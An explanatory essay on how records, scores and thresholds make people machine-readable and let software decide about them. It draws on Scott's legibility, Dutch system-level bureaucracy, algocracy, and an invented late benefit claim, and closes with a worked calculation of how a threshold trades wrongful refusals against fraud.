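# The machine-readable world: how people become data for machines, and what is lost when machines decide about them

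## The idea and the terms it rests on

"Machine-readable world" is a loose name for a society in which organisations record people, things and places in forms that computers can process, and computers then act on those records with little or no human involvement. The phrase has no single author. Geographers, designers, a technology writer and an artist have used it, or something close to it, and they did not all mean the same thing.

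The idea of a machine-readable world joins two claims. The first is that people and things become readable to machines when a form, camera or sensor turns them into data that software can process without a person interpreting it first. The second is that machines act on that data. The first can happen without the second, and one can welcome the first and still have doubts about the second. A library catalogue makes books machine-readable without deciding anything, whereas a library system that blocks a borrower's card as soon as her fines pass ten pounds makes a decision about her.

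### Where the phrase comes from

The adjective "machine-readable" is much older than the phrase "machine-readable world". In 1976 Congress widened the legal definition of US government records to include "machine readable materials", according to CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, a copy of the notes to the federal statutes. The definition in the US Code (2011) lists them with books, papers, maps and photographs.

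Campaigners for open government later turned the adjective into a term of praise. They wanted public bodies to publish data that anyone could load into a program, such as a spreadsheet, in place of a scanned page from which someone would have to retype the figures. How readable is readable enough was harder to settle. Tauberer (2010), in *Definition of machine readability?*, a message to an open-government mailing list, put it on "a sliding scale". At the bottom is a PDF that is only a picture of a page, further up a PDF with text that a reader can copy, and further still a web page whose markup identifies what each part is. He added that the answer depends on what a person wants from the file. (A computer can measure the margins of a scanned page perfectly well, but nobody wants the margins.)

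Under the US Code (2018) and the federal government's data *Glossary*, data are machine-readable if they are in a format "easily processed by a computer without human intervention" and no "semantic meaning" is lost. The second condition is easy to meet for bus timetables but much harder for facts about someone's life. The privacy scholars Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum have used the same term to complain about online tracking.

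Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, applied the word to the whole physical world. In a 2019 essay for the magazine, he forecast a "mirrorworld", a digital counterpart of the physical world in which all things and places would be machine-readable. In a talk reported by AR Insider's *XR Talks* (2019), he described it as a third platform, which would scan everything else after the web had linked information and social media had linked people. He said the main thing is that "it makes the world machine-readable, so you could search ...". AR Insider remarked that this is basically the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection), which seems fair. In that talk Kelly promised search, which benefits the person searching. He was not talking about decisions about the people who turn up in the results.

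In *The Robot-Readable World* (2011), a write-up of a talk, Matt Jones of the London design studio BERG compares two handheld computers. The Apple Newton had sophisticated software for recognising its owner's handwriting, while the Palm Pilot required its owner to learn a new way of writing. Jones wondered about extending the Palm Pilot's approach to everything else, by covering our surroundings with markers, codes and radio tags so that robots could read them. On this view, readability can come from people changing their habits as well as from cleverer machines.

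The artist Trevor Paglen emphasised what images do. *Operational Images* (Paglen, 2014) takes its title from the filmmaker Harun Farocki's term for images that do things in the world instead of representing it, such as those a military system uses to track a moving object. Paglen spent about six months calling and writing to the laboratories and companies that make such images, and came away convinced that they rarely bother to produce a version a human could look at. *Invisible Images (Your Pictures Are Looking At You)* (Paglen, 2016) extends the claim to images in general, arguing that machines now make the overwhelming majority of them for other machines, "with humans rarely in the loop". Software can analyse a digital photograph even if no one ever opens the file, whereas neither a person nor a machine can read undeveloped film.

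Paglen gives no count to support "overwhelming majority", so the claim is best read as an informed observation. It is also about images, and does not show that people have dropped out of most decisions. In a 2017 interview with Abrams for Artspace, he gave the example of a self-driving car, which takes a great many pictures every second to navigate. Those pictures add enormously to the number of images nobody sees, but they are not evidence of whether people still take part in other decisions, such as those about pensions.

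The definition that best combines the two claims is older than all of these essays. The geographers Martin Dodge and Rob Kitchin used the phrase "machine-readable world" in the subtitle of a working paper, *Codes of Life* (2004). In the journal version, they described a move towards a world in which every person, object, transaction and place has an identification code that software can read and act on "independent of human control" (Dodge and Kitchin, 2005). To show how far this had gone, they listed the more than twenty items with codes on them in Dodge's wallet on 14 July 2003, from a season ticket to a pub receipt. Logging in to a bank from home took at least fifteen separate codes.

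They also cautioned that each database gave only a partial view of a person, and they rejected the idea that technology alone would settle the outcome. The lucrative market in fake identity cards for under-age drinkers showed that people find ways round a code.

### Records, models, scores and thresholds

A *record* is a stored description of one person, thing or event, in a form that a computer can process. It is never the whole of the person. Dodge and Kitchin revive an old distinction between data, from the Latin for "give", and *capta*, from the Latin for "take". Whoever builds a database takes some facts and leaves the rest, because nobody can store everything, and the choice has consequences for the people described. (States were doing this on paper long before computers, to achieve what the political scientist James C. Scott calls legibility.)

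A *model* is a calculation that turns a record into an estimate of something the record does not contain. For instance, a lender can use a computer to work out from thousands of old loans how income, past arrears and other details relate to repayment, and then to estimate whether a new applicant will repay. That estimate is a *score*, say 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Before a system can act on a score, someone has to set a *threshold*, the value above or below which the system acts. With fingerprint readers, Dodge and Kitchin explain, the computer stores a numerical code for the print and accepts a match at a set threshold of reliability. A threshold that is too strict turns away the rightful owner, and one that is too lax lets strangers in. The choice depends on which of those mistakes the person choosing minds more, so it can't be made by mathematics alone.

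Plenty of automated decisions need neither a model nor a score. A program that compares two dates can close a file.

### The decision loop

A *decision loop* is the cycle in which a system gathers data, infers something from them, decides, acts, and learns from the result. Paglen's account of licence-plate readers in Texas follows this cycle almost step by step. In January 2016 the company Vigilant Solutions signed contracts with a handful of local governments in Texas, according to documents obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

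1. Cameras on police cars photograph the plates that pass. This is the gathering.
2. Software turns each picture into letters and numbers and checks them against a list of plates linked to unpaid court fines. From a match it infers that the owner owes money.
3. The match flags the car, which amounts to a decision to stop it.
4. An officer pulls the driver over and offers a choice: pay by card on the spot, with a 25 percent fee on top for Vigilant, or go to jail.
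5. The company keeps every plate reading, so that the next search runs on a larger database.

The fifth step is a limited form of learning, and the software behind a social-media feed goes further. Paglen said in a later interview with Dazed that it monitors how long a person looks at each image and which kinds seem to excite her. An operator can use those measurements to choose what she sees next.

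Engineers and lawyers have names for the different places a person can occupy in such a loop. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like someone at the wheel of a car that steers itself. With the *human out of the loop*, the machine decides and acts, and no person sees the case unless someone complains. Paglen told Abrams that factory inspection has gone this way: a worker used to pick up and check each product, and now a camera and an algorithm do the checking.

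These names describe an arrangement on paper. They leave open how much the person knows and how much she is free to do. The Texan officer is physically present, talks to the driver and makes the stop, but software chose the car and the scheme leaves him two options to offer. Is he in the loop? He is certainly there for step four. (The law has its own test for when a decision counts as solely automated.)

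### A claim that arrives late

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A woman claims a benefit she is entitled to. On 1 March the agency writes to ask for proof of her income by 15 March. She is in hospital from the 10th to the 19th and sends her payslips on the 20th, five days late. The online form has fields for her name, claim number, income and the date, but none for the reason she is late.

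Real claimants come close to this. News From The States reported that Tyree Collins of Indiana found out at his pharmacy in 2026 that he had lost Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. He had unknowingly missed a deadline for sending in his pay stubs. He could no longer afford some of his medicines, and he cancelled two doctor's appointments. The state files such cases under "noncompliance", which covers any case where the agency did not get the papers in time. Kiowa County Press' *Indiana’s Medicaid enrollment decline could be harbinger of US future* points out that a closure on that ground does not establish that the person was ineligible, and that thousands of those recipients later returned to Medicaid. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes a Michigan woman who was refused Medicaid by the state after her illness had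 kept her in hospital for weeks at a time. An attorney who helped her attributed the refusal to an IT error.

The invented claim now goes to three offices. In one, an officer opens the file, sees that the payslips came late and rings the claimant, who explains why. The officer asks for the discharge letter and, if the rules allow her to excuse a late claim for good cause, she excuses it. The form had no place for the reason, but the officer could take it into account because the claimant was able to explain it in their own words over the telephone.

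In the next office, the officer has a score on her screen. A model built from past claims estimates a 0.81 chance that this one will fail, largely because past claims with late papers were refused more often. Any score above 0.70 appears in red with a recommendation to close the claim. The officer still has to press the button, so there is a human in the loop, and she can ring the claimant as her colleague did. But to do so she now has to set aside a recommendation, perhaps with ninety other red files waiting. Whether she rings depends on her time, her authority and how far she trusts the score.

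In the last office, no officer handles the claim. At midnight on 15 March, a program finds no payslips, closes the claim and sends a letter to a flat where nobody is at home to open it. To do this, it only has to compare two dates. If the agency instead waited for the payslips and let the score decide, the claim would close with the threshold at 0.70 and stay open with it at 0.85, though nothing about the woman would have changed. The agency could also put a human on the loop by giving a supervisor a list of the night's closures and the power to stop any of them. For this claim, though, the supervisor would see only a due date and an empty field.

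Human officers can also make poor decisions. In another Indiana case, reported by News From The States, Ellie Dahlkamp discovered that the agency had denied her application with four days left before her deadline. Her local office told her that staff had assumed she could not produce the documents in time, though they could have phoned her to ask. So we should compare the third office with officers as they actually behave, including those who don't call applicants before denying them.

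Judging that office raises three questions. The first is what it means for the woman that a machine reads and governs her when she cannot explain herself to it. The second is whether the arrangement is efficient. Dodge and Kitchin list the promises of such systems, including lower staff costs, faster processing and less human error, and treat them as rhetoric, which does not show that they are false. A claim that no officer handles is presumably cheap to close if one ignores the hours the woman spends getting it reopened. The third question is what oversight was lost with the officer, and whether the agency would restore it by having a person check at the end of the process.

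## What it means for a person to be machine-readable

Officials were turning people into records long before there were computers to process them. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called the aim of this work *legibility*, the extent to which an authority can see, count and compare the people it governs. The benefit claimant with the late payslips is legible in this sense. The agency has her name, claim number, income and date in the same format as everyone else's, so it can sort her claim among thousands without knowing anything more about her.

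### Legibility before computers

Scott's simplest example is the road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut, which he describes in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), an essay that restates the book's argument. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it takes them there, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own. These names work well for locals, but if a driver bleeding after a crash tells the ambulance dispatcher that she is on the Durham Road, the dispatcher can't know which one she means. On state maps the road is Route 77, a name that identifies the road exactly, even to a stranger, but doesn't indicate where it goes.

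Early rulers knew little about most of the places they taxed. Units such as the bushel and the ell varied from one town to the next, few people had a fixed surname, and local elites deliberately obscured local conditions. Officials who did not know what a district could pay sometimes demanded too much, which provoked flight or revolt, and sometimes collected too little. Standard measures, land registers, censuses and permanent surnames let officials compare districts without depending on local guides.

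A Welshman who told a court that he was John ap Thomas ap William had identified himself to anyone who knew Thomas and William. The court knew neither of them and made him take a permanent surname. In 1427 the Florentine state tried to list the names, wealth, homes, land and ages of all its inhabitants. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so surnames were less common where the state had less administration. Scott says the survey failed largely because Tuscans, who had a fair idea of its purpose, were slow to cooperate.

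His best-known case is the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, which officials valued for the timber revenue they brought the crown. Foresters marked out sample plots, sorted the trees into five size classes and used the geometry of cones to estimate how much wood each class held. They combined these estimates with assumptions about growth to make tables of how much to cut each year. The tables left out the fodder, thatch, nuts, kindling, resin and medicinal bark that villagers took from the same trees.

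Then the foresters remade the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of a single species and age in straight rows. This worked for nearly a century, giving steady yields at low cost, and other countries copied it. But the new forest used up the soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Growth fell steeply, storms and disease did more damage, and foresters paid for fertiliser and tried to reintroduce birds.

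The damage began when foresters simplified the forest to match their tables. Leaving mushrooms out of the tables did no harm by itself, because the mushrooms were still in the forest. Similarly, a form with no field for the claimant's reason is a nuisance while an officer can still phone her, but she loses the benefit once the agency has removed the officer.

People also change how they live to suit what is recorded about them. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, as a way to estimate a house's size from the street. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as they could, and Scott says the effects on their health lasted for more than a century.

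The political scientists David Laitin and Russell Hardin both criticized Scott's argument. Laitin objected that the evidence was selective, because an author who can choose from all of history will always find cases that fit. Hardin thought that Soviet collective farms failed because of bad incentives, not because planners ignored local knowledge. Scott's examples are therefore better evidence of how legibility can do damage than of how often it does. Scott did not think that states should stop collecting information. He pointed out that an authority needs legibility to pay disability benefits just as it does to watch its political enemies. He also thought that large companies simplify at least as drastically as states do, because for them the simplification has to be profitable.

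### Categories and capture

An authority that replaces local descriptions with standard ones has to choose the standard, and the choice usually leaves somebody worse off. Bowker and Star (1999) studied classification systems from medical codes to racial registers under apartheid. In *Sorting Things Out*, they argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this dangerous but inescapable, and not always bad.

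One of their examples is the American census. In 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in the data it routinely collects. Before that, someone with a black mother and a white father had to leave out one parent. People who identified as multiracial and their families had marched on Washington over the question. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change because they feared that distinctions important for policy would disappear. Groups that relied on the old counts could also find the new ones harder to use.

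People can also use a category without believing in it. Bowker and Star cite Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists increasingly use the terms of the standard diagnostic manual with each other and with their accounting departments, though they frequently don't believe in the categories. A patient's record can therefore be complete and in order even when the psychiatrist who wrote it doubts that it describes the patient.

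In *Surveillance and capture*, the computer scientist Philip Agre contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. The familiar one, surveillance, draws on experience of secret police and pictures Big Brother watching. The other, which he calls *capture*, draws on the everyday practice of computing, in which designers reorganise what people do so that a computer can track it in real time. A spy usually prefers his target to carry on as normal, whereas a systems designer changes the job. A courier, for example, may have to scan each parcel at the depot, at the van and on the doorstep. The courier could deliver the parcel without these scans, but the software can follow only the steps that are recorded.

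The Palm Pilot is a small-scale example of capture, because its owner had to learn a new way of writing. Some designers hoped that devices would instead detect what was going on around them, but Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, warned that such devices involve difficult trade-offs. Machine learning has since made it much easier to do without the special handwriting.

### From forms to streams of data

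The fullest account of what machine-readability means for people is a chapter by Solon Barocas, Margot Hanley and Helen Nissenbaum in *Being Human in the Digital World*, a collection of essays by different scholars. They distinguish *top-down reading*, which describes a person by filling in categories fixed in advance, from *dynamic reading*, which infers facts about her from streams of data, using a model that its operator continually adjusts to some purpose. (They admit that their sketch of dynamic reading is something of a caricature.)

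Their example of the change is close to the claimant's case. A caseworker interviews someone who is applying for benefits and writes up what she heard. Not long ago, a computer could use that account only after somebody had split it into fields, each with a list of permitted answers. Now the caseworker can record the whole story, spoken or written, and a language model can pick out the relevant details. Proponents say the model could even make the decision. Under this system, the woman who was in hospital could explain what happened without needing a field for her reason.

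That is an improvement in one respect, but which details are relevant depends on what the operator wants. If the agency adjusts its model to find good reasons for lateness, the model will pick out the hospital stay. If the agency adjusts it to predict which claims will fail, the same account may count against her, for example because people who mention hospitals tend to miss the next deadline too.

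A dynamic model may also use no concept that a person would recognise. Barocas and co-authors imagine a health insurer whose software sorts an applicant only by whether she would be a desirable customer for a particular plan, without ever inferring that she has early Parkinson's disease. An applicant who finds a wrong diagnosis on a paper form can ask the insurer to correct it. This applicant can't, because the software made no diagnosis, and "undesirable customer" isn't a mistake about her health. After each round, the operator checks the outcomes and adjusts the model again. This is the learning step of the decision loop, and it is why such systems need so much data.

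The chapter applies the distinction to several systems, starting with the telephone menu. Old touch-tone menus made callers listen to a list of options, none of which quite fitted, and press a number. Early voice systems offered the same options but made callers say them aloud, often in an unnatural accent. This saved the company effort by shifting it to callers. Newer systems invite callers to explain the problem in their own words, but may then send them to the same two departments as before. If so, the old menu was less misleading, because callers could hear how few options they had. Software can also use a caller's voice to estimate age, sex, class and mood, and a company could use those estimates to decide who waits longest.

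Recording the claimant's story in full has the same weakness. If the agency's software can only close the claim or keep it open by the old rules, a better account of her situation hardly matters.

Facial recognition can be troubling even when it works, apart from its well-known problems of error and bias. Checking that a face matches the one stored on a key fob is fairly uncontroversial, since the owner presumably agreed to store it, but picking a stranger out of a crowd is more contentious. In 2020 news broke of Clearview AI, a company that claimed to have built a database of over 100 million people by copying pictures from public social media accounts. A detective can follow a few suspects at most, while a camera network can check everyone who walks past. This difference in scale weakens the defence that people have always watched other people and that the software only makes them more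 efficient. More accurate systems also make it harder to go to a demonstration without the police knowing.

Barocas and colleagues see little wrong with doctors using machines to diagnose skin cancer, although the technique reads the body in much the same way as facial recognition does. Their reason is that the doctor owes a duty to the patient and both want the right diagnosis. In a 2017 study in *Nature*, a model trained on 129,450 labelled images distinguished malignant from benign lesions about as accurately as human experts. Barocas and colleagues are wary of taking such results at face value, and assume only that such a system is good enough to be useful in a clinic. They are less comfortable with phone apps that use the same technique. By 2017 app stores offered 235 dermatology apps concerned with skin cancer, and studies found them far less accurate than clinical tools. It is also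 unclear what the apps' makers might do with the pictures.

Netflix falls somewhere in between. In 2000 it began asking customers to rate films with stars, and recommended films that people with similar ratings had liked. Later it relied more on what customers did, such as when they paused, what they searched for and which programmes they gave up on. It also ran about 250 experiments a year, each on some 100,000 users, for example to see which picture made people choose a new film. Supporters of this approach say that Netflix's predictions of what users choose went from 2% to 80% accurate in twenty years. The authors are not convinced that this settles the ethical question, and it may not even measure how well Netflix knows its customers' tastes, because Netflix arranges the screen from which they choose. Someone who picks the film at the top confirms the prediction, but she might have picked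 any film placed there.

### Whose purposes?

From these cases, Barocas and colleagues conclude that machine-readability is neither good nor bad in itself, and that much depends on whose purposes it serves. This is why they can object to a camera in the street and accept one in the clinic. It is also why they are uneasy about recommendations, which a company may say serve the viewer when they also serve those who pay to have their products recommended.

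A good purpose doesn't answer every reasonable objection to a system that reads people. Suppose that a national health service photographs every patient's skin at every visit, uses the pictures only to look for cancer, and lets nobody decline. The system is accurate, saves lives, and serves the patients' own interests about as well as any system could. Someone who doesn't want to be examined, or would rather not know, still has a reasonable complaint that has nothing to do with accuracy or exploitation.

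One could reply that the patient's own purposes include deciding who examines her body. Barocas and colleagues might well agree, since they suggest that the threat to autonomy may be the deepest problem and appeal to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. But serving a person's purposes would then include asking her permission, and a system can do her good without asking. It seems clearer to ask separately what a reading is for and what happens to someone who refuses it.

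There are also readings that people should not be able to refuse. When a tax office compares bank records with tax returns, it doesn't benefit the tax evaders it catches, but few people would object. The chapter allows for such cases by mentioning society's goals as well as the person's. Somebody then has to decide which of society's goals are important enough to justify a reading that people can't refuse, and they can't determine that by studying the software.

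### What machine learning changes in Scott's picture

Scott used the term "high modernism" for planners' confidence that they could redesign society on scientific lines. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade adapt the term to the present. They argue that machine learning continues the old bureaucracies' work of sorting people into classes and acting on the result. The classes are now much finer. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and a viewer's next choice can move her from one to another. So machine learning discards much less information than a census form does.

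One worry is that people no longer know how an organisation has classified them. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that people respond to the categories others put them in. Some come to fit the description and others fight it, and officials may then change the category. None of this can happen if people don't know the category exists.

Farrell and Fourcade's main example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s lenders routinely judged applicants by race, sex or marital status, and refused loans across whole neighbourhoods that were poor and mostly black, a practice known as redlining. Anyone could see it on a map. After the law forbade it, lenders turned to scores for individual borrowers, and some now use signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Farrell and Fourcade warn that racial disparities can survive this change and become harder to see. Residents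 of a redlined street had the same grievance and knew who their neighbours were, whereas someone rejected because of her phone battery has no obvious allies and probably doesn't know why she was rejected.

The computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier emphasise a different change in *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, published in Schneier on Security. They argue that people no longer have to make the world legible themselves, or even look at the result. Software turns raw data into categories, and other software acts on those categories. In Scott's forest, the forester could at least read his own table. Now, they write, software may make the world legible to some other person or program and leave whoever is in charge unable to read it. If that is right, the caseworker's manager may know no more than the claimant about why the software treated her as it did.

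They also think that Scott's criticism of *datafication*, the turning of more and more of life into data, still holds. This is compatible with Farrell and Fourcade's point that machine learning discards less. A model can find patterns in thousands of details that a clerk would have ignored, but only if a sensor or form recorded them. If the woman's hospital stay never reached the agency's computers, a better model will not find it.

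Raghavan and Schneier go further than their evidence when they say that the attempt to run society through rigid systems "was always doomed to fail". They themselves say that the age of systems was largely an improvement, since laws are better than rulers. But some of their examples are useful for judging Farrell and Fourcade's argument. Restaurants have renamed themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to appear in map app searches, and Amazon drivers have hung smartphones in trees to game the software. Like the French peasants with their windows, these people have worked out how a system classifies them, or at least what it rewards, without anyone telling them.

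So hidden categories do not always leave people helpless. The drivers can try something, soon see whether it worked, and share what they learn with each other. Someone who applies for a mortgage once in ten years can't learn that way, and neither can a claimant who receives a single letter closing her case. The loss that Farrell and Fourcade describe is probably worst where decisions are rare and important.

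### The harm of being unreadable

The economist Brad DeLong argued in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), a reply to Scott, that being readable can also protect people, because a state that cannot see a village cannot defend its residents from local strongmen. He granted that Robin Hood and Maid Marian survive because the Sheriff of Nottingham cannot see into Sherwood Forest, but he called that "just a stopgap". His main example of a strongman is Flavius Apion, a great landowner in the late Roman Empire whose thugs beat up tenants who displeased him.

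Scott's own material supports DeLong here. The local elites who kept weights and measures obscure were protecting themselves from the state, presumably not always to the benefit of their poorer neighbours. Scott also notes that an outsider in a community he can't read depends on a local guide, who may manipulate him. The villagers depend on that guide too, if only he can vouch for them. But Apion, the landlord in DeLong's story, was also the head of the emperor Justinian's bureaucracy. Better records might have helped the tenants under an honest official, but under Apion they would have given the landlord more information about his tenants.

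Records also let strangers deal with each other. According to Cato Unbound's summary of his reply to Scott, the economist Donald Boudreaux welcomed standard information because it lets entrepreneurs work together over long distances, and he called the Social Security number threatening but useful. A bank usually won't open an account for someone who can't prove her identity. A polling clerk may have to send away a voter whose name he can't find on the register, and a benefits office can't pay a person whose identity and income it can't establish. Identity documents also depend on each other, so someone without a birth certificate may have trouble getting the card she needs for everything else.

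People can suffer in this way because a single document is missing, as Tyree Collins did when Indiana ended his Medicaid over missing pay stubs. Thousands of people returned to the programme after the state had removed them for "noncompliance". They were not necessarily eligible all along, since some may have lost income in the meantime, but their return does suggest that a missing document is poor evidence that someone is ineligible. Collins needed the state to have his pay stubs, or to ask him about them before it cut him off, and greater privacy from the state would not have helped him.

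### Resistance and its limits

People who object to online tracking can use software to resist it, much as Tuscan households resisted by stalling in 1427. This is usually called *obfuscation*, which means hiding true information among false or useless signals. Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum built two well-known obfuscation tools that run inside a web browser.

TrackMeNot sends fake queries to search engines in the background. If a woman makes 20 searches a day and the program adds 80, a query picked at random from her log has a one in five chance of being hers. But her real searches are still in the log. If she looks up the same rare illness every evening for a week, those searches may well stand out from the fake ones, and a search company that learns to recognise the fakes can delete them.

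The browser extension AdNauseam can hide its user's interests from advertisers by clicking on every advertisement. Suppose that one visitor in fifty wants a certain pair of shoes. People who want the shoes click more often than others, so a click normally raises the advertiser's estimate that a visitor wants them. But AdNauseam clicks whether its user wants them or not, so her click carries no information about whether she does, and the best estimate is still one in fifty. However, hardly anyone clicks on everything, so an advertising company can notice this, ignore her clicks and go by the pages she visits instead.

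Both tools can make a profile less reliable, and they let people protest without giving up the web. Any further effect depends on how many people use them and how hard the trackers try to filter them out. Few people may want to use them. Marichal (2025), in *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, describes the flood of online content as a wave that people are choosing to ride, and compares their acceptance of algorithms to a social contract in which they hand over the choice of what to look at. This account is plausible for a video feed, which a person can close, but much less so for a credit score or a benefits system.

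Obfuscation is least useful to people in that position. It works when a person wants nothing from an organisation that depends on the truth about her, but the claimant's benefit does depend on it. If she sent the agency five false payslips along with the real one, she would be committing fraud and burying the one document that proves her case. A box on the form for her reason, and an officer with the authority to act on it, would help her more.

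## What it means to be governed by machines

A system that stops a payment governs the person who was relying on the money, because she then has to find the rent somewhere else or spend the week on the phone trying to get the payment back. When a government takes a census, it learns how many people live in each house and how old they are, but nobody loses their income the next morning because of their answers.

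In *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation*, which uses Uber's drivers as its case, Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht divide this kind of control into representation, direction and intervention. These roughly mean describing people, setting a goal for them and acting on them. For the claimant with the late payslips, the representation is the empty income field, the direction is the rule that papers must arrive by 15 March, and the intervention is the closure of her claim at midnight.

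### Algocracy, algorithmic regulation and algorithmic governance

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher defines *algocracy* as a system in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He intends the word to be neutral and doesn't mean that computers have seized power. He builds on the sociologist A. Aneesh, who compared algocracies with markets, where prices constrain people, and with bureaucracies, where laws and regulations do. The three systems can overlap, as when a benefits agency writes its regulations into a program.

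An algocracy can still involve many people, as in Danaher's example of an Amazon warehouse. Every item that arrives gets a barcode, and an algorithm assigns it to whichever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. When an order comes in, a worker follows a route that the algorithm has plotted. This method apparently wastes less and moves stock faster than grouping similar products together. The worker understands its purpose but couldn't find an item without the algorithm.

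*Algorithmic regulation* has a narrower meaning. In her paper of that name, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2018) applies it to decision-making systems that manage risk or alter behaviour by continually generating knowledge from data about whatever they regulate. The operator sets a goal in advance, and the system either adjusts itself to reach it or prompts someone to adjust it. A road toll that rises minute by minute until traffic thins out would fit. Yeung does not require the goal to be public, unlike an older definition by the regulatory theorist Julia Black, quoted in IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, which requires a "publicly stated objective".

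Algorithmic governance is wider than regulation in Yeung's sense, because nobody has to intend the result. *Algorithmic governance* (Katzenbach and Ulbricht, 2019) defines it as coordination between actors that is based on rules and uses particularly complex computer procedures. Restaurants renaming themselves to suit map searches fits this definition, but it isn't regulation in Yeung's sense because the map companies had presumably not set out to change what restaurants are called.

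The definitions classify the program that closes the late claim differently. It belongs to an algocracy, since it limits what both the claimant and the agency's staff can do. It hardly counts as algorithmic regulation on Yeung's original definition, because it collects no stream of data and never adjusts itself. It would fit the looser definition in *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021), which covers sustained, intentional attempts to use algorithmic decisions to influence behaviour or manage risk. Comparing two dates is probably too simple to meet Katzenbach and Ulbricht's definition, though they allow that complexity depends on the context. "Algocracy" is the most useful term here because it includes simple programs, which can govern people as thoroughly as complex ones.

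### From street to screen to system

The standard account of how software took over official decisions is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), which describes three stages. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, officers deal directly with citizens and have enough discretion that their decisions effectively become the policy. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, officers work within software that sets the questions and proposes the answer. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software decides the routine cases, and discretion passes to the people who design the software.

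The main example is the Dutch system of student grants. At first, officials judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. Occasionally the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

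Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print letters. But automating one step requires an office to standardise the steps before it. To print letters from a template, the grants office had to define categories of decision. Once it had categories, it could assess more cases by a standard method. That method needed only certain facts, so the office could standardise the form as well. This is one way a form can end up with no field for a claimant's reason, even though nobody decided that reasons don't matter.

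By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 specified in great detail how to assess applications, and data-entry staff replaced the officials who had judged them. The computer made and printed the decision, and a person considered the application only if the student objected. After another reorganisation in the 1990s, students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the system could get their parents' incomes from the tax authorities.

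Speeding fines changed in the same way, but much faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a court made the final decision. Then the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computers sent out the fine. Driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast cost the same whatever the circumstances. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might once have paid less, but the new law didn't allow such reductions. At first the penalty notice didn't even give the agency's telephone number.

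Not all of this is regrettable. Muellerleile and Robertson (2018), in *Digital Weberianism*, quote the sociologist Max Weber's view that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", that is, the more it keeps love, hatred and other personal feelings out of official business. By that standard, Bovens and Zouridis say, the system-level bureaucracy is the high point of legal authority, because a computer isn't influenced by seeing who came by car. They are less sure about the intermediate stage. Citing research by Groothuis and Svensson, they report that most errors occurred where software only partly supported officials and the officials relied on it too heavily.

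*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people submit each year. Officials handle the rest, but software selects these cases, for example because a return matches a rule about possible fraud. Even if officials have full discretion over the returns they see, they have none over the other 90%.

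These decisions also affect each other. The tax decision fixes a person's official income, which other agencies use to work out means-tested payments. A mistake in that figure can reduce several payments at once and may be hard to undo. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff sometimes could not delete a decision the agency had withdrawn and could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

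Officials kept some of their discretion, because they can still choose how to enter a case, but most of it moved to the system's designers, who have to settle what a vague legal term means before a computer can apply it. For instance, the designers of the student grants system built one reading of the travel expense rules into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. An official who misread the same rules would have got it wrong only for the students whose files she handled.

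Zouridis and colleagues point out that programmers still formally work under the authority of ministers and senior managers, who must approve each new application. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a group of developers works in a separate building from the main operation and periodically brings management proposals for small changes. But a manager who approves a change may not understand all the choices it involves.

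Bovens and Zouridis limit this history to large agencies that handle many similar cases under laws of the form "if this, then that". They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

### What a threshold decides

Simple arithmetic shows how much discretion a designer can exercise by setting a single number. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to estimate *p*, the probability that a claim is fraudulent. This score is different from the claimant's 0.81, which estimated the probability that her claim would fail for any reason. Let *H* be the harm of refusing an honest claimant and *F* the harm of paying a fraudulent one.

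If the agency refuses the claim, it makes a mistake only when the claimant is honest, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost of refusing is therefore (1 − *p*)*H*. If the agency pays, it makes a mistake only when the claim is fraudulent, so the expected cost of paying is *pF*. Refusing is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*H* < *pF*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *H* < *p*(*H* + *F*), so the agency should refuse when

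*p* > *H* / (*H* + *F*)

Suppose a fraudulent claim costs the agency £4,000. If the agency puts the cost of refusing an honest person at £1,000, the threshold is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. At £16,000, it is 16,000/20,000, or 0.8.

If a thousand claims each score 0.3 and the scores are accurate, about 300 of the claims are fraudulent and 700 are honest. With the threshold at 0.2, the agency refuses them all, and 700 honest people lose their money. With the same claims, model and law but the threshold at 0.8, the agency pays them all and loses £1.2 million to fraud.

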